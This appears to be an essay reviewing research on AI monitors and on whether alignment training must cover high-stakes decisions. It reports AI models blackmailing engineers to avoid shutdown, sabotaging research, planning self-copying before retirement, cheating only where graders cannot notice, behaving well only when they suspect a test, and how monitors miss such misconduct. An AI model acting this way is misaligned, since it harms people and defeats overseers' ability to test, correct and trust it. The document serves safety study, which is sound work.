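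Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of misconduct that it is hard to find one that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, excluding seven kinds of misconduct. These kinds were new only relative to the safety training, because the underlying language models' pre-training data probably covered many of them. The researchers used another language model to check whether any of the excluded kinds remained in the training conversations. It usually flagged less than 1% of the conversations for each kind, but it flagged 7.8% for one kind, in which a model tries to control the user. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model.

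They then combined the guard model's score with a detector's score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_OOD(x).

They chose the largest weight λ that did not lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. The last column shows recall for monitors with both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance added.

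| Misconduct absent from training | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with disguised harmful requests ("jailbreaks") | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed software tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Using tools secretly | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming in its written reasoning | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
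| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The paper gives average recall as 38.8% without detectors and 45.7% with them (39% and 45% in its abstract). These averages include an eighth set, of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, on which recall was already about 91%. The average for the seven unseen kinds alone rose from 31% to 39%.

The detectors helped mainly with kinds of misconduct that the guard model already caught fairly often. Lies about tools take up only a few words of a conversation, so they hardly affect its perplexity. The Mahalanobis distance used the guard model's own representation, which may not encode differences that were irrelevant in its training. An ensemble of five guard models did no better than one, because their outputs were too similar.

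Feng and colleagues also compared small monitors equipped with detectors to larger guard models. In the Qwen2.5 family, a monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model with 32 billion parameters. The small monitor was better at catching scheming but worse at catching attempts to control the user. The result did not hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest monitor with both detectors had a recall of 34.8% and the largest guard model alone had 40.4%. Adding both detectors to that largest model improved its recall by only 0.4 percentage points, perhaps because the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for its size.

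The researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4% of them but only 1.8% of the insecure code, because the Swahili conversations were far more unusual by this measure than the code.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance left average recall at 44.8% and reduced the false-positive rate on Swahili conversations to 7.6%, which was still more than seven times the rate on familiar ones. So a few examples can reduce a known kind of false alarm, but somebody has to notice it first and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

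### Varied training data as an alternative

Companies' guard models train on many more kinds of misconduct than this restricted set contains, which might make detectors unnecessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained seven guard models, each on the original data plus one of the seven kinds. For each kind, they counted the conversations caught by at least one of the six models that hadn't trained on it. They compared this count with the number caught by a single guard model trained on all six other kinds. If the single model caught more, the variety of its training data had helped in a way that similarity between the untrained kind and any one of the six couldn't explain.

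The results were inconsistent. With Gemma 2 9B, the single model had higher recall than the six separate models together on scheming (82% against 58%) and secret tool use (41% against 24%), similar recall on flattery (about 58% for both), and lower recall on jailbreaks (61% against 69%). Scheming was the only kind for which the single model did better at every size in both model families. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

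However, their comparison may understate the value of variety, because six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. Averaged over the seven kinds, the single Gemma 2 9B models caught 52% of the misconduct they had not trained on, while the original guard model with both detectors caught 39%. Part of this advantage came from similarities between kinds of misconduct, such as the two that involve tools. Still, broader training helped more on average than adding detectors, though neither method caught more than 2% of the insecure code.

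### When failures are rare

A monitor with a low false-positive rate can still raise far more false alarms than true ones when failures are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious failure, a monitor with 45% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 220 false alarms for every failure it catches.

| In a million conversations | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a failure | 100 | 45 |
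| Without a failure | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only about one alarm in 223 is real, and 55 failures raise no alarm. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, people spend about 335 hours to find 45 failures. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000, for half of the alarms to be real at the same recall.

Feng and colleagues' detectors helped less at a stricter threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, where none of their combinations raised the guard model's average recall by more than 2.3 points. Some real conversations are also unfamiliar but harmless. If 1% of the million conversations were harmless ones in a new language, and the monitor flagged 98.4% of them, the number of false alarms would nearly double.

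The alarms are still useful for deciding where to look, because a flagged conversation is about 45 times as likely as an average one to contain a failure. A slower, more expensive check could then examine only the flagged conversations. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, people would have about 140 conversations to review, 40 of them containing failures. The second check could not find the 55 failures that the first monitor missed.

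### Acting cautiously

Some researchers propose training AI systems to respond to unfamiliar situations by asking for help or taking a safe fallback action. How readily a system should ask for help depends on how much worse an error would be than asking. If an error would be 1,000 times as bad, the system should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1%. But this rule requires a reliable estimate of that chance, and a network's confidence is often least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

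In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) studied a learner that can't undo a disastrous mistake but can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that its performance can approach the mentor's while it asks less and less often. The proof assumes that the learner can apply what it learns to similar inputs, so in practice the learner would need a representation in which inputs that look similar call for similar actions.

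That assumption can fail in a simple video game. In CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand wall in training, so it may learn to go to the wall rather than the coin. Starting with *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Tu Trinh and colleagues studied whether such agents could avoid this mistake by asking for help when the coin was somewhere else. The simple rule of asking for help when a level was taking too long worked better than sophisticated OOD detectors. That rule only works where wasted time does no harm, because the agent asks after it has already gone wrong.

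Letting a system stop when it is unsure can make it safer with little loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told language-model agents that they could quit a task, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, this raised the agents' safety scores by about 0.4 and lowered their helpfulness scores by 0.03. The instruction relied on the models' own judgement of risk, so it offers little protection when a model is confidently wrong about the risk.

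In other settings, caution does much more harm. A monitor that blocked every flagged conversation would have shut out almost all of the Swahili speakers in Feng and colleagues' test, so the harm can fall mainly on people left out of the training data. Waiting for a person can also take too long. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar scene on a motorway can't just stop in its lane, so its developers have to make sure that its fallback manoeuvre works in scenes that were absent from training.

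## Whether alignment training must cover high-stakes situations

A system that can stop or ask for help still has to do so when the stakes are high. Whether it does depends on its alignment training, which is meant to give a model the values and conduct its developers intend. Developers have plenty of ordinary conversations to use for this. They have no stock of real cases in which a model could seize control of a government and had to decide whether to do it, and they would rather not wait for any. But they can write or simulate such situations. The argument that they should has three premises:

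1. Capable AI systems will face high-stakes decisions unlike any in their training.
2. Ordinary alignment training is compatible with both good and bad conduct in those decisions.
3. Training on a broader range of situations would rule out more of the bad conduct.

If all three premises are true, developers have a reason to broaden the training. Even then, broader training might not be enough to produce good conduct, and it might not be necessary, because something else might produce the same conduct.

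### Varying decisions and contexts

Seth Herd proposes broadening alignment training to cover more kinds of decisions and more contexts. The decisions would include whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to run the world, and how a model should think about itself and its goals. The contexts would vary in their details, their length and how much the model can reason before acting. For example, a notice that the model will be shut down could arrive in a one-line message or in the middle of a week-long programming project.

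A model trained on many decisions, but only in short, tidy dilemmas, might act well only in such dilemmas, while a model trained on a single decision in many contexts might handle only that decision reliably. Thirty decisions and 40 contexts make 1,200 combinations. Forty examples could include every decision and every context at least once, but the experiments on images and robots suggest that developers would need considerably more examples than that.

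Herd expects broad alignment training to add only a modest burden, because most training would still concern ordinary uses. He also warns that it could backfire if developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason very well, then add a final stage in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A strong reasoner might later decide that this conclusion was mistaken. Broad alignment training therefore has to be consistent with the rest of the training, which also rewards solving hard problems and keeping users engaged.

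### Whether the decisions will be new

One objection to the first premise is that most new situations recombine elements of old ones. A model that has learned what blackmail is, and that it is wrong, may not need an example of an AI system blackmailing an engineer to recognize that this is wrong too. If the model represents the act separately from who commits it, it can apply what it learned to the new case, just as a model that represents color and shape separately can identify a blue square after seeing only blue circles and red squares.

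Many decisions can probably be judged from their parts, but in some the combination changes the answer. Deleting old backups is routine, and so is following a manager's instruction, but following a manager's instruction to delete a backup that holds the only remaining copy of evidence against that manager is not. A rule that adds up the acceptability of the parts would wrongly approve the deletion.

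A familiar decision can also arise from a new form of input. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in a short text that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. In the other version, an agent receives a stream of office data, including lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about updating to a new model. The agent would have to infer from this data that the current model is about to be retired and that copying is possible. They argue that answers to the first version are unlikely to represent conduct in the second, and that alignment training has the same flaw. They call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

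Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, provide more concrete evidence for the premise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of their alignment training consisted of conversations without software tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it was not enough in tests where the model acted as an agent. In one test, the model reads a company's emails and discovers that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe the model. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, gives blackmail rates of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

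Rare high-stakes decisions also have little influence on training. Suppose one decision in a million is high-stakes, and a mistake in it does a million times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Those decisions account for half of all the harm the system could do, but only a millionth of the average training loss. Developers can correct this by giving high-stakes examples more weight, if they have any.

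### The coin and the wall

The standard demonstration of the second premise uses the game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand wall, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In the usual failure on unfamiliar inputs, the system becomes incompetent and may, for example, fall into a pit. An agent with the wrong goal can still get a long way. As with the rules for the red and yellow pixels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level.

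The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in as few as 2% of training levels made the agents miss the coin much less often, though they still missed it sometimes. This supports the third premise, since a small amount of the right variety had a large effect.

The coin game is an unusually favourable case, however. The researchers knew that the coin's position was what mattered, they could generate any number of levels, and the game scored every attempt correctly. Under the ratio bound, reducing the share of levels with moved coins from 100% to 2% could require about 50 times as many training levels. A computer can generate those easily, but writing 50 times as many ethical dilemmas with good answers is harder.

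For a language model, the two rules might be "be honest" and "be honest when somebody can check". If people could check every answer in training, both rules fit the data perfectly. Herd thinks large models probably represent such fine distinctions, so training for honesty might mainly reinforce the narrower rule.

### Where the data give no answer

One rule can be more likely to be learned than another even when both fit the training data. Pre-training on human writing gives a language model expectations that may determine which rule it learns in alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues think this explains the blackmail. They suggest that where alignment training has gaps, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. In many science-fiction stories, an AI turns on people.

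One experiment changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not called Claude. The decision was the same in both cases, so some of the model's good conduct evidently depended on the name. Misconduct was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name change can't fully explain it.

Training can also change a model's behavior in situations very different from the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of which said that AIs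 should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

In a control experiment, a model trained on equally insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the examples asked for the code for a security class. The outputs were the same in both datasets, so the difference must come from what they implied about the assistant, which was deceiving people in one and helping them in the other. The variety of the examples also mattered, since training repeatedly on 500 different examples spread the misconduct less than training on 6,000 for the same number of steps.

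This complicates the second premise. The insecure code contained no information about how to answer questions on ruling the world, so two models could fit it perfectly and still answer those questions differently. But training on it moved the answers in a particular direction. A model seems to have some general representation of what kind of assistant it is, and examples in one area can change that representation for every area.

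If bad code can make a model worse in general, a small set of good examples might make it better in general, without covering every dangerous situation. But ordinary training tasks that reward small deceptions could also make it worse in general, and no list of high-stakes scenarios would include those tasks. Even after training on bad code, about 80% of the answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so this kind of training can't guarantee how a model will behave in any one situation.

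### Teaching a model why

Kutasov and colleagues tried both approaches on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in honeypots, which are staged scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to do wrong.

The researchers first trained the model directly on situations like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted. They then had the model produce answers with extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. These answers more often explained the ethics of the choice.

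The other dataset consisted of conversations in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around somebody's oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. The assistant faced no dilemma of its own and took no action.

| Added training | Size (tokens) | Misconduct in the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
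| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in situations close to the test had surprisingly little effect. Adding the reasons for the action had a much larger effect, and training on advice matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data. On a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct, training on test-like scenarios did not improve results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on cases like the test, because doing so reduces the misconduct that the test detects without making misconduct much rarer elsewhere.

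The comparison has a weakness because the two datasets differed in the quality of their answers as well as in their situations. A model rewrote every answer in the advice dataset using the relevant part of Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the 22% without any added training. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the test-like scenarios, so test-like scenarios with equally careful answers might also have improved the audit results.

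The experiment also does not show that training can leave out high-stakes subjects. The advice concerned problems with moderately high stakes, and some of it was about evading oversight, which the honeypots also test. The model's conduct carried over from advising to acting. In Herd's terms, the training covered much of the decision but not the context, which was enough for these tests.

A second set of experiments used training material even less like the tests. The researchers generated documents about the constitution, in the style of ordinary pre-training text, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on these and then on ordinary conversations. With a large set of this material, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. Models learned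 the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form, perhaps because they acquire most of their knowledge from documents. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) similarly found that teaching models the content of a specification of their conduct improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

These gains persisted through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for answers that score well. During that stage, performance on the honeypots improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. The tools were never useful, and the requests stayed the same. The effect was small but statistically significant. This is the closest test so far of Herd's suggestion to vary irrelevant details.

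### Success in tests and doubts in practice

Anthropic reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to May 2026 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. However, Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on scenarios like those in the test, so a good result from either is weak evidence of how it would behave in new situations. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Later models' pre-training data may include descriptions of the blackmail test, since Anthropic published it in 2025. The experiments avoided this problem by using models whose pre-training ended before then.

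The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

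The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their datasets and singled out the ones that worked best, while Lindsey's "often" describes attempts in general. If one dataset in ten generalises well, a team that tests all ten can publish a success even though alignment training usually disappoints. The separate audit gives some protection against mistaking a lucky dataset for a good one. But developers can select datasets this way only if they have a test that resembles the situations they care about, and they have no such test for the most serious situations. Lindsey's statement is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it rests on wider experience than one series of experiments.

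Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating.

### Harm categories with few examples

Coverage is usually partial, and a kind of harm may appear in alignment training only a few times. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, examined how much weaker alignment is for these rare categories and whether changing the training order can help.

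The researchers used preference training, in which each example pairs a request with a safe and an unsafe answer. Training raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one, measured against a fixed copy of the model called the reference. They started with three models of eight or nine billion parameters from which other people had removed the built-in refusals. They compared ordinary training, which presents the examples in random order, with a curriculum that begins with easy examples.

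An example counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer ŷ is already closer in meaning to the safe answer y⁺ than to the unsafe answer y⁻:

m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻),

where cos is the cosine similarity between the representations of two answers. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, the margin m is 0.3. The curriculum sorts the examples by m and divides them into three stages. Within each stage it adds harder examples gradually, and after each stage the newly trained model becomes the reference.

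The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests from three other collections. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training requests together made up 14% of the training data but 39% of the test data.

| Categories | Harmful answers, random order | Harmful answers, curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Common in training | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rate of harmful answers fell most in the rare categories, by 22 percentage points compared with 12 in the others. The proportional reductions were almost equal, at 75% and 73%. The models gave harmful answers about 1.8 times as often in the rare categories before the change in training order, and 1.7 times as often after it. The better order made training more effective for both groups, but most of the relative disadvantage of thin coverage remained. Rare categories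 may also be harder for other reasons, since the experiment did not vary how often each one appeared.

Both methods used the same examples, so the result still shows that how much a model learns from a given range of situations depends on how developers train it. A failure in an uncovered area therefore doesn't prove that more coverage was the only way to prevent it. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up 2.1% of the training requests, harmful answers fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. But these were direct requests for harmful text, most of them easy to recognise, and the study included no agents or decisions about power or oversight.

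The quality of the labels also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues checked two widely used safety datasets, a judging model classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in one of them as unsafe, though they were less harmful than the alternative. A developer could add many new situations with labels like these and still be training the model on bad advice.

### Which dimensions to broaden

Developers of the coin game could list everything that might vary, but nobody has such a list for ethical decisions, which is a serious problem for the third premise. A team might vary the industry, the user's tone and the length of the task, but not think to vary whether a human reads the result. In the MOOD experiments, variety also helped the guard models on average, but they still missed nearly all the insecure code.

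Even with a complete list of attributes, there would be far too many combinations to cover. Widening the range of numerical attributes also spreads the examples more thinly. Doubling the range of each of 20 attributes makes the region about a million times as large, so the same number of examples is about a million times as sparse.

But if the right decision depends on only a few attributes, training needs to cover only combinations of those attributes, provided the model has learned to ignore the rest, as in the sparsity theorem. Varying the irrelevant details helps the model learn to ignore them. So high dimensionality alone is no reason to give up on broad training. It is hard to know which attributes are relevant, but the success of the advice dataset is encouraging, because stating the reasons for a decision points to the attributes that matter, while an example of the right action alone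 does not.

A different objection is that training can reward cheating. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues that models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat to get them. According to Wiblin's summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

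Suppose a model gains one point for cheating if graders miss it and loses ten if they notice. They notice in 80% of tasks, always of the same kinds, which the model can learn to recognise. Compared with never cheating, cheating on every task loses an average of 7.8 points per task, while cheating only where graders can't notice gains 0.2. Training therefore favours selective cheating over honesty. Broader coverage improves conduct only where the rewards are right. Adding more situations with the same graders would teach the model more accurately where it can get away with cheating.

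### Staged scenarios and suspicion of tests

High-stakes training scenarios are also all staged, and developers can't easily change that. A model that learned "never blackmail anyone" would behave the same way throughout training as one that learned "never blackmail anyone in a staged scenario". Looking staged is therefore a feature like the red pixel, and adding more staged scenes doesn't separate the two rules. If the scenes have a recognisable style, the training may even make the model better at detecting it.

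Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the usual example. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said the model seemed to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests because it had realised they were tests. Anthropic's own publications support the weaker claim that recognising the tests explains part of the model's good results, but not all of them. Kutasov and colleagues attribute its near-zero blackmail rate to training on similar scenarios, and they report misconduct elsewhere. In the model's 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that suppressing its internal representations of being in a test made it misbehave more in some scenarios, but generally no more than earlier Claude models.

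It has since become common for models to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure does not measure how often suspicion changed the model's behavior. A model that was equally suspicious in real work would also have no way to behave well only in tests. The danger arises when a model is more suspicious in tests than in real work. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it suspects 96% of tests but only 10% of real situations, its measured rate of misconduct is 2% and its actual rate is 45%.

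The little evidence from real use is more reassuring than this example. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often "metagame", or reason about how they are being tested or scored. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when observed. The gap may be partly due to what models think a test is for, since a model that sees a warning as an artificial obstacle, for instance, might conclude that the test is about getting past it. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models.

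Developers can make scenarios harder to recognise by building them from real material. OpenAI takes conversations from actual use, removes identifying details, and has new models continue them. For agents, another model simulates the responses of the software tools. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the simulation, and newer models may recognise scenarios that earlier ones did not. Real conversations also contain few high-stakes decisions, so the most realistic material provides little coverage of the situations developers most need to include. The advice dataset partly avoids this conflict, because people do ask models for advice about dilemmas, and a model has less reason to treat such a question as a test.

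Measuring how often models suspect a test is also becoming harder. Researchers usually check a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A model like this could recognise a staged scenario without mentioning it in its written reasoning.
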